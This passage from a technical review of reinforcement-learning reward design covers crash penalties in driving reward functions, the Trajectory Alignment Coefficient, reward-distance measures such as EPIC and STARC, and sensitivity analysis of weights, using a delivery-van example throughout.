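| Town driving in CARLA, a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
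| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA function gives 1 for every metre of progress, so half of a one-kilometre trip earns 500. It measures collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.00002, so even a total wreck subtracts almost nothing. The weight would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual value, for a total wreck at the halfway point to rank below staying parked. Even at that weight, a total wreck halfway through a two-kilometre trip would rank above staying parked.

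Measuring progress as a fraction of the route avoids the dependence on trip length but creates another mismatch. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half the route, so they get the same score, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

The van's function would fail the comparison if parking were an option. A parked van scores 0 and a successful 30-minute trip scores −30, because the function gives no credit for a delivery. This didn't matter while the van only chose between routes. If a delivery is worth 60 minutes, a trip on route A scores 30 and driving ranks above parking.

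The utilities in the table depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting and often assumed a one-kilometre trip because the publication gave no length. They expect other reasonable assumptions to leave the overall result unchanged. They didn't calculate utilities for the nine publications they studied less closely, but the functions in those publications appeared to have the fault about as often.

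A single mismatch shows that a function is wrong but not how to correct it. The designer can raise the utility of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one, and these repairs may affect other trajectories differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes keeping the written function and learning a correction to add to it. The training method discourages corrections on pairs that the written function already ranks as people do, so most of the change affects the pairs that function ranks wrongly.

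### The indifference point

A function can rank all three outcomes correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful trip has a utility of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking have the same expected utility when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. The function ranks driving above parking at any higher success rate, so it tolerates up to one crash in six trips. With a success rate of 90%, driving scores 4, although few people would get into a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

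For any three outcomes in this order, the indifference point is

p = (U_parked − U_crash) / (U_success − U_crash),

where each U is the utility of the outcome. The reviewer can compare this number with the risk that people accept, but a distance is easier to judge. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the usual distance. Knox and colleagues therefore use the formula

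kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

In the example, p/(1 − p) is 5, so the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per collision. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, the function allows one collision every 55 kilometres.

The two published functions that ranked the crash below staying parked were more lenient still. The intersection function has an indifference point of 0.835, almost the same as in the lecture's example. Its trips are only about 20 metres long, so it tolerates a collision every 0.11 kilometres. The function for driving among pedestrians has an indifference point of 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, which comes to 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The original calculation prints the utility of this crash as −515.71, but its final result matches −2,342, the value that follows from the car's stated speed.)

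For comparison, Knox and colleagues used estimates of how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. They estimated the figure for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. American society permits 16-year-olds to drive but bans drunk driving, so the two figures give a rough idea of how much risk it accepts. Even under the stricter of the two published functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. Police reports miss many minor collisions, but they would have to miss nearly all of them to explain such a large gap.

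A reviewer can also calculate a penalty from an acceptable risk. Suppose people demand at least 100,000 kilometres per collision, and trips are 10 kilometres long. That requires 9,999.5 successful trips for each crash. If a successful trip has a utility of 10 and parking has a utility of 0, the utility of a crash has to be about −100,000 instead of −50.

The van with the added credit for deliveries is much more cautious. With C at 10 million minutes, a crash subtracts about 10 million from the utility and a successful trip on route A adds 30, so the trip has positive expected utility only if the chance of a crash is below about one in 333,000. Route A's crash risk is one in a million, which is within that limit.

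### The objection from learning

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that such heavy penalties could stop an agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so it may correctly conclude that it scores best by not moving. It then stops practising and never becomes good enough to make driving worthwhile. The table shows the largest crash penalty at which driving still scores at least as well as parking, again with success worth 10 and parking worth 0.

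| Crashes per trip | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,990 |

With a penalty of 100,000, even an agent that crashes once in 10,000 trips would do better to stay parked.

In reply, Knox and colleagues point out that the best penalty for training depends on how well the agent currently drives, but the true reward function describes the task, which doesn't change as the agent improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or adding hints explicitly and rigorously. For example, the designer can fix the true penalty first, begin training with a much smaller one and raise it gradually to the true value. The smaller penalty acts as a temporary shaping reward, and by the end of training the agent is optimising the true function.

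A changing penalty needs its own tests. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing with deliberately bad hints, looking for cycles in which an agent can collect reward repeatedly, and comparing the results with those of a version in which the hints stop changing. It also suggests periodic human audits when a learned model supplies the reward.

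### Loopholes found in trained agents

Checking for loopholes needs a trained agent, but the reviewer can still compare trajectories on paper. The reviewer takes a trajectory in which the agent did something undesirable, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the utility of both versions. If the original scores higher, the function probably contains a loophole.

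Many functions reward speed as a substitute for progress. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a car can then earn a progress reward while driving away from its destination. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving publications. They suspect the researchers noticed the obvious ones during training and adjusted the reward to remove them.

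### The four warnings

Passengers' comfort is an attribute that is often missing. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave it out. But adding an attribute can create a new conflict. The utility functions in two other publications they reviewed penalise hard braking, which may be the safest response to a sudden danger.

Redundant attributes count the same harm twice. Suppose the van's collision penalty, C, is 10 million minutes, including 2 million for repairs, and the designer adds a separate penalty for all repair costs. The van then behaves as if C were 12 million. Deleting the separate penalty would fix the double counting, but it would also remove the van's reason to avoid ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into its parts and removing only the repairs.

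Designing a utility function by trial and error is a warning sign because a function that suits one learning algorithm may work badly with another. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. The check still allows a designer to revise the function after watching an agent if the agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want.

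Incomplete descriptions matter because details outside the reward function can change its effect. Only one of the ten publications studied in detail fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time steps. In the intersection task, for example, the function subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second, so a parked car scores −1 with a 20-second time limit. When something blocked the car's view, the researchers allowed 60 seconds, which lowers the parked car's score to −3. If the other utilities stay the same, a car that crashes on more than one trip in three can then score higher than a parked one.

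Discounting can have a similar effect. With γ at 0.99 and ten time steps per second, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value, and a crash a minute away hardly counts. For tasks that have a natural end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally.

Some algorithms also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. In Knox's example, a designer sets the reward for a collision at −1,000,000 and for success at 1. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision counts as only −1. Parking earns 0, so the agent gets a higher average reward by driving whenever it succeeds on more than half its trips, no matter how large a penalty the designer set.

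### Written records

A reviewer who has only the finished function can't tell why the designer chose it. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose recording the design choices for each reinforcement learning system in a Reward Report. The report states what feedback the system uses, which performance metrics the designers considered, and why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate. It also sets conditions for updating the report after people have evaluated the system in use.

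The van's report might state that C is 10 million minutes, that the operator supplied this figure in a swing-weighting exercise, and that the function ignores noise. It might also require a new review whenever a road opens. That rule would have prompted a review of the designer's C of 1 million when route B opened.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that many of the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so checking outputs afterwards is not enough. They want regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations to use reward reports, which they expect will help outsiders audit design choices and challenge them in court. A report can't correct a bad weight, but it gives these outsiders something specific to dispute.

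### Evidence that reviews help

The driving review is good evidence that the checks can find serious faults in published work, but it did not test whether designers who use them build better agents. In the 2024 lecture, Knox said reward design had no best practices yet and listed validated ones as future work. Abouelazm and colleagues also called for a framework for validating reward functions. They found that many publications still applied a single hand-set penalty to every collision, whether it was a slow scrape or a fast impact with a pedestrian.

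Knox provisionally advises starting with the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure and, if possible, combining them in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the function ranks gambles over those outcomes as people do, and evaluates the result. The second and third checks therefore happen during design instead of at the end.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this approach into a formal procedure. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks, for example, are both ways of saving time. The designer then chooses something measurable for each underlying objective and draws a graph of which measures affect which others. An algorithm uses the graph to find the cheapest set that covers them all, leaving out any measure whose causes the set already covers.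 Finally, people compare invented trajectories to determine the weights.

The procedure removes redundancy, but it can introduce other faults. In one example, Shi and Knox measure collision avoidance by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian would score badly on that measure. The questions about weights also never overlap, so the answers can't contradict each other. This guarantees consistent weights, but it prevents the procedure from detecting when a person's judgements are inconsistent.

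A utility function written by a language model still needs review. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that giving the model an extremely detailed description of the objective often produced a function no better aligned than giving it no description. The first three checks apply equally to functions written by models and by people, because they require only the function's terms and the utilities it assigns to a few trajectories.

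## Measuring agreement between a utility function and people's preferences

Comparing a car that crashes with one that stays parked shows whether a utility function ranks that one pair correctly. Over dozens of pairs, most functions get some right and some wrong, and a designer choosing between two functions wants to know which better matches people's preferences. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarizes the comparisons as a score between −1 and 1. Calarina Muslimani and five co-authors proposed it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used it to evaluate the functions that EARS produced.

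### From preferences to a score

A person first looks at pairs of options and says which option in each pair is better, or that the two are equally good. An option can be a single trajectory or a gamble over several. The designer then calculates the expected utility of both options and notes which one the function ranks higher. The last step is to compare the two sets of rankings using Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistical measure of agreement:

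score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. Without ties, the score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. The person doesn't have to compare every possible pair, and nobody needs to know the true utility function.

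The example function assigns a utility of 10 to a successful trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash, so a trip has a higher expected utility than staying parked if the chance of a crash is below one in six. The gamble in the table is a trip with a 10% chance of crashing.

| Preferred option | Other option | Utilities under the function | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Parked | 10 and 0 | Yes |
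| Parked | Crash | 0 and −50 | Yes |
| Success | Crash | 10 and −50 | Yes |
| Parked | Gamble | 0 and 4 | No |

The function agrees with the person on three pairs out of four, so the score is (3 − 1)/√(4 × 4) = 0.5. If the designer raises only the crash penalty, to above 90, the gamble ranks below parking and the score rises to 1. At exactly 90, the gamble and parking tie, and the score is 3/√(4 × 3), or 0.87.

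Rescaling the utilities does not change the score. Adding potential-based shaping rewards does not change it either, as long as the options in each pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states.

### Choosing the pairs

A score of 0.5 means little without the list of pairs it was calculated from. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses the same car example but also compares the gamble with a certain success and a certain crash. The function ranks both of these easy pairs correctly, so it gets five out of six right and scores 0.67, but an agent using it would be just as willing to accept a 10% chance of crashing.

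The score also counts every disagreement equally. Suppose another function assigns 0 to success, 10 to parking and −50 to a crash. Its only mistake on the four pairs is to rank parking above success, so it also scores 0.5. A car with this function would never leave its parking space, while a car with the original function would drive even if it crashed on one trip in ten.

A utility function can get a perfect score even if one of its weights is badly wrong. A crash penalty of 91 is enough to score 1 on the four pairs, but most people would also rather stay parked than accept a crash risk of 1 in 1,000. Matching that preference requires a penalty above 9,990. The pairs therefore need to include gambles close to the highest risk people will accept.

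The researchers took trajectories from partly trained agents and chose equal numbers of poor, middling and good ones to get a varied set. They then tested how many a person would have to rank, using 54 reward functions for a small grid world. Scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. Even a ranking of 12 trajectories is informative because it settles the order of 66 pairs.

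### Two studies with practitioners

A study used the same grid world, Hungry-Thirsty, to test whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. An agent moves around 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to spend as much time as possible without hunger. The weights are hard to judge by eye. Two of the functions differed in only one of their four weights, 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained on the first averaged about 32 steps without hunger per 200-step episode, while those trained on the second averaged about 1.

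Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of functions and tried to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the agreement score, and to 95% when a chart of the disagreements was added. They also found the task less demanding with the score, rating it about 2 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2. Three of the 11 made no mistakes without the score.

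The researchers ranked the trajectories by the time the agent spent without hunger, rather than asking a human expert, and used the same measure to decide which function was better. The study is therefore good evidence that practitioners can use the score when the preferences behind it are correct, but a human expert might misjudge some trajectories.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners a harder task, using a person's preferences. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags, and its reward is a weighted sum of eight attributes. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the eight weights to match the choices. After each adjustment, all eleven saw the utilities their weights gave to the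 trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the score.

The researchers then trained agents on each practitioner's final function. On average, the agents touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score and in 20% if not. The five practitioners without the score could have worked it out from the utilities on their screens, so the advantage came from having the comparisons summarised. Tuning the weights still took many adjustments, an average of 44 for practitioners with the score and 50 for those without it.

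These averages come from very few people. The standard errors are 0.18 for the group with the score and 0.20 for the group without it. With five participants, the mean and standard error can both be 0.20 only if one person's agents landed on the pad nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person had done as well, the group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

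Muslimani and colleagues also assume that the eight attributes are sufficient to express the objective. This is reasonable for Lunar Lander, because agents trained with the environment's default weights landed on the pad every time. Designers of new systems have no such evidence, but the score can sometimes reveal a missing attribute. Suppose two routes for the van have the same travel time and collision risk, but one passes 200 homes at night and the operator prefers the other. The van's function gives both routes the same utility at any value of C, so changing C can't bring the score to 1. But if the two routes in every pair the operator sees are equally noisy, the function can score 1 even though it leaves out noise.

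### Fitting weights to the score

An algorithm can also adjust the weights, but the score is awkward to optimise because it changes only when a pair switches order. Muslimani and colleagues therefore devised a smooth version called Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(u₁ − u₂)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 for an agreement and −1 for a disagreement, so the average approaches the original score.

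Soft-TAC differs from the usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model mainly in how much influence it gives badly misranked pairs. In the usual method, these pairs keep a strong influence on the weights, even if the preference was a mistake or depends on something outside the list of attributes. In Soft-TAC, a pair's influence shrinks as the disagreement grows. The researchers tested both methods on 1,429 comparisons of lap times from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using them to learn a weight on a car's progress. The usual method stopped at 0.5 because the misranked pairs cancelled out the rest, while Soft-TAC reached 7.0. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 seconds for cars trained with the other weight.

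The results in Lunar Lander were less clear. Soft-TAC's agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts and the usual method's agents in 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A designer who learns weights this way needs new pairs to test them, because a high score on the pairs used for fitting shows only that the weights fit those pairs.

### Predicting which agent people will prefer

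The score is most useful if it lets a designer discard bad functions before training agents on them. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built this step into a system for designing racing agents. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions and the system keeps the five with the highest scores. It then trains an agent on each, and a model that can interpret video compares the agents in all ten possible pairs. The system adds these preferences to the data for the next round. Because the driving clips vary in length, the researchers based the score on average reward per step.

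To test whether the score predicts success, Ma and colleagues pooled 400 preferences from their experiments and calculated each reward function's score from random samples of different sizes. For each pair of agents, they predicted that the one with the higher-scoring reward function would win the comparison. These predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the sample contained about 100 preferences. The system collected at most 40, in up to four rounds of 10, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

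Differences between the two tests may explain why racing needed 100 preferences when 12 trajectories were enough in Hungry-Thirsty. Those 12 trajectories supplied 66 error-free comparisons in a tiny world, and the researchers checked them against a larger sample instead of against later preferences. The racing preferences were noisier. The video model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79% of the time. The racing test may also somewhat overstate how well the score predicts preferences, since the 400 preferences to be predicted included the ones used to calculate the score.

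### Distances from a reference function

When a reference function is available, as in a benchmark whose creators wrote the true reward themselves, a designer can measure how far another function is from it without asking people about individual trajectories. A useful distance has to remove differences that don't affect behaviour before it compares the rest. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, two functions with different numbers can then have a distance of zero. Subtracting one function's numbers from the other's doesn't work, because equivalent functions can have very different numbers. For example, the van's weights of 1 and C are equivalent to 60 and 60C. Subtraction also fails if all the rewards are tiny, because a function and its exact opposite are then numerically close.

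Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward with

R̂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor, S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over the draws. This removes potential-based hints. If a hint makes it more rewarding to enter a state, it makes it less rewarding to leave that state, and the formula adds the two effects together so that they cancel. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to the next, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one. Correlation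 ignores scale and added constants.

One example is a small grid in which an agent walks past a cliff. Two of the reward functions have the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the best route under one of them detours away from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, so it reflects a difference that would not show up in a test on the non-slippery grid.

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so many of its transitions are impossible, such as jumping across the map in one step. The training data contains nothing like them, so a learned reward function's values for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this problem and proposes DARD, a distance that uses the environment's rules to draw the next state. However, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards for impossible transitions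 can still affect DARD's result.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes a kind of difference that EPIC and DARD don't. Suppose one version of the van's function subtracts 10 million minutes when a collision occurs. Another subtracts 10 minutes whenever the van takes route A and 30 minutes whenever it takes route B, which are the expected collision penalties on those roads. Every policy has the same expected utility under both versions, so their STARC distance is zero.

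The two versions are equivalent only while the risks stay the same. If the risk on route B doubles, the first version adds an average penalty of 60 minutes, while the second still adds 30. A designer therefore has to calculate a STARC distance for the environment in which the agent will work. EPIC is meant to be independent of the environment, which is an advantage if nobody knows yet where the agent will work.

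| Distance | Differences removed | Depends on how the environment behaves | Limits on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, constants, potential-based hints | No | Upper limit, relative to the size of the rewards |
| DARD | Scale, constants, potential-based hints | Yes | None proved |
| STARC | The same, plus how an action's reward varies with the next state around a fixed average | Yes | Upper and lower limits, relative to the range of achievable utility |

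EPIC sets an upper limit on the regret of an agent that follows the best policy for one function when the other is true. The limit rises with the distance between the functions, but Skalse and colleagues object that it also rises with the size of the rewards. If individual rewards are in the thousands but the best and worst possible policies differ by only 1 in utility, a guarantee that the agent will lose no more than 5 is worthless, because it can't lose more than 1. EPIC's limit also requires the sample to include every transition that either function's best policy uses, and it becomes looser if some of those transitions are rare in the sample.

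STARC compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies. If the proxy ranks a new policy at least as high as an old one, switching to it costs at most

U × (best true utility − worst true utility) × distance,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on which two functions the designer compares. There is also a matching lower limit. For any two functions at a given distance, some switch that the proxy approves of loses at least a fixed fraction of that gap, in proportion to the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC lacks such a lower limit and can assign a positive distance to functions that rank all policies alike.

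A STARC distance distinguishes small errors from large ones, unlike the strict test for hackability. If the true C is 10 million minutes, a proxy that sets C to 9.9 million is much closer to the true function than one that sets it to 1 million.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In larger environments a designer has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be far too high. In a simulated target-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and an equivalent version of it, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates still put the functions in the expected order, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second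 target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reverse of the true one.

### Value alignment verification

A designer may only want to know whether an agent is aligned, not how misaligned it is. Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider and Scott Niekum proposed methods for testing this in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the methods define alignment in terms of optimal policies, need a known true reward function and give a yes-or-no answer.

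Badly wrong weights can pass a definition of this kind. If the van can only choose between routes A and B, any C above 3 million minutes passes, even one that would make the van choose wrongly if a new road opened. According to the paper that introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a test based on optimal policies is also too narrow for agents that learn while in use, because people then care about everything the agent does before it reaches its best policy. The coefficient can distinguish functions that share a best policy but rank the other options differently.

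### Trajectories outside the sample

The van that chooses its own speed shows that a high score can be misleading. Suppose people compare trips at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. The designer's C and the correct one give the same ranking of these speeds, so the function scores 1. If the comparison also includes 60 and 70 km/h, the function ranks only four of the ten pairs as people do, and its score is −0.2. The van will drive at 70 km/h, a speed missing from the first comparison. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a test set can guarantee accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the function changes the data.

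A reference function doesn't solve this problem if the sample is too narrow. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, which it rewards more than the goal. They measured the EPIC distance from the true reward to both Mirage and a reward learned from comparisons, using transitions from three sources.

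| Reward function | Random actions | Expert agent | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | less than 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward earned −5.2. Mirage appears better than the other function on transitions from random actions or from the expert, although the agent trained on it did far worse. Random movement rarely reaches the misleading spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture exposed the fault because it often went around the wall and then wandered off the direct path.

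In the same experiments, one learned reward function failed in this way unintentionally. The method that produced it trained an agent at the same time, and that agent earned a respectable −5.4. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished function earned −27.3. The researchers suggest that the function was reasonable for the transitions the first agent had made but not for those the new agent explored.

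One response is to collect preferences again after training, using the new agent's trajectories, as the Gran Turismo system does in every round. People then judge the behaviour the function currently produces, although any correction may make the next agent behave in a new way. The van would have to drive at 70 km/h before the operator could object. Invented trajectories like those in EARS let the operator make the comparison beforehand, but only if the designer's range of speeds includes 70 km/h.

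## How far the weights can be wrong before decisions change

Even after careful elicitation and review, every weight remains somewhat uncertain. Sensitivity analysis varies the weights to test whether that uncertainty affects the agent's decisions. If the van takes the same route for every plausible value of C, the designer can stop trying to measure C more precisely.

### Varying one weight

The simplest method is to change one weight, hold everything else fixed and note where the best option changes. For routes A and B, the van switches routes at the break-even value of C, which is 3 million minutes. The operator set C at 10 million, so A would still be the right route if the true value were as low as 30% of that. No value above 10 million would make B better.

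When the van chooses its own speed, there are limits in both directions.

| Best speed | Range of C, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 70 km/h | Below 1.5 million |
| 60 km/h | 1.5 to 4 million |
| 50 km/h | 4 to 12 million |
| 40 km/h | 12 to 33 million |
| 30 km/h | Above 33 million |

With C set to the operator's figure of 10 million, the van drives at 50 km/h. That would remain the best speed if the true C were up to 60% lower, but only up to 20% higher, so any further questions to the operator should concentrate on higher values. Even if the true C were 15 million, driving at 50 instead of 40 would be worse by the equivalent of only 1.5 minutes per trip.

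### Varying several weights together

Two weights can each pass this test and still lead to the wrong choice if both are wrong at once. Suppose route A passes 200 homes at night and route B passes none. The operator would accept 0.02 extra minutes (1.2 seconds) per trip to spare one home. If h is that number of minutes, A is the better route when

C > 3,000,000 + 100,000,000 × h.

With h at 0.02, the threshold is 5 million.

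| C, in minutes | h, in minutes per home | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.02 | A |
| 6 million | 0.02 | A |
| 10 million | 0.035 | A |
| 6 million | 0.035 | B |

A designer who varied only one weight at a time would see the first three rows and miss the fourth.

The remedy is to map the whole region of weights in which an option stays best. On a graph with C on one axis and h on the other, the condition above is a straight line, with A better on one side and B on the other. Each further route adds another line, and A is best wherever it beats every other route. With a weighted sum, if A is best at two points, it is also best everywhere on the straight line between them. A designer who thinks C lies between 7 and 14 million and h between 0.01 and 0.03 therefore only has to check the four corners of that rectangle. A is best at all four, so it is best throughout the rectangle.

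### Sampling weights at random

With ten weights there are more than a thousand corners, and A will probably lose at some of them. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis instead draws thousands of sets of weights at random and reports how often each option comes first, along with the average of the weights that put it there.

Suppose the designer ignores noise and draws C evenly between 1 million and 10 million. Route A wins in 78% of the draws. The average C is 6.5 million in the draws where A wins and 2 million in those where B wins. The operator can then consider which average is closer to their own view, which may be easier than naming a value for C unaided. If the designer includes noise and draws h evenly between 0 and 0.04, A's share falls to 56%.

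These percentages depend on how the designer draws the weights. If C is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 million as between 2 and 4 million or between 4 and 8 million, A wins 52% of the time instead of 78%, although the range is the same. The 78% is therefore the probability that A is right only if the designer considers every value in the range equally likely.

The shares also ignore how much is at stake. An option that wins 95% of the time could be disastrous in the other 5%.

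### Minimax regret

Regret is the utility lost by choosing an option other than the best one under the true weights. If nobody can say how likely each value of C is, the designer can calculate the largest regret that each option could cause and choose the option for which this figure is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret:

choose the option x that minimises max over w of [best utility under w − utility of x under w],

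where w ranges over all the weights that remain plausible. Suppose C lies somewhere between 1 and 10 million minutes.

| Route | Regret if C is 1 million | Regret if C is 10 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 0 | 4 minutes |
| B | 0 | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |

Route A is the safer choice because wrongly choosing it loses the equivalent of at most 4 minutes per trip, compared with 14 for B. The designer needs to check only the two ends of the range, because each route's regret is greatest at one of them.

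Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the option whose worst possible utility is highest, which can lead to a different choice. If C lies between 1 and 4 million, the worst case for both routes is 4 million, where A scores −34 and B scores −36, so maximin picks A. But A could be 4 minutes worse than B if C is really 1 million, while B could be at most 2 minutes worse than A, so minimax regret picks B. Maximin doesn't account for how much the van gives up when collisions matter less than feared.

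The advice also depends on the range, which someone has to justify. With a lower end of 1 million, A has the smaller maximum regret only if the upper end is above 5 million.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies minimax regret to agents that make a sequence of decisions, and combines it with questions about whether a reward exceeds a given number. Each answer narrows the reward's possible range, and the questions can stop once the largest possible regret is small enough. For the van, asking whether C is above 3 million settles the choice between A and B whatever the answer. Asking whether C is above 5 million settles it only if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, C lies between 1 and 5 million, and either route could be up to 4 minutes worse than the other.

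Finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is computationally hard because even a small task can have an enormous number of policies. Regan and Boutilier reduce the work in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* by using only the policies that are optimal for at least one plausible reward function. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) finds these policies faster by using the condition that a reward function must meet for a given policy to be optimal. The designer can also exploit the structure of a reward that is a sum of separate attributes. Regan and Boutilier tested such methods on self-managing computer systems and assistive technology in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), and note that good policies often don't need a completely specified reward.

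### The case for equal weights

Well-known evidence suggests that exact weights often matter little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology graduate students. The predictors were each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Predictions from statistically fitted weights, tested on students not used to fit them, had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three predictors on a common scale and weighting them equally gave 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, but that figure comes from only 23 of the students.

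Weights fitted to a small sample can do worse than equal weights because they also fit the sample's noise. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they beat equal weights on new data. A designer who learns ten weights from a few dozen comparisons should expect a similar problem.

With equal weights, people still have to choose good predictors and know whether a higher or lower value of each is better. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but bad at combining the predictors. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features the doctors had recorded did.

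The result is less reassuring for an agent that has to make trade-offs. Suppose two attributes have the same spread and their right weights are 0.75 and 0.25, but the agent weights them equally. The correlation between the right scores and the agent's scores then depends on how the attributes vary together.

| Correlation between the two attributes | Correlation between right and equal-weight scores |
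|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Students with good grades tend to have good exam scores as well, so almost any positive weights put them in a similar order. The order of the van's speeds depends heavily on the weights, because every gain in time brings more collisions. Once a designer has discarded options that are worse on everything, the remaining ones tend to involve the same kind of trade-off, where a gain on one attribute brings a loss on another. With equal weights, routes A and B tie, because on scales from 0 to 1 each route scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other.

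A high correlation across all options is weak evidence about the quality of the one option the agent picks. Suppose the scores from the right and wrong weights have a correlation of 0.76 and both follow a normal distribution. An agent choosing from 10 random options will on average fall short of the best one by about 0.4 standard deviations of true utility. With 1,000 options, the shortfall is about 0.8. The same error in the weights therefore loses more utility when the agent searches more options.

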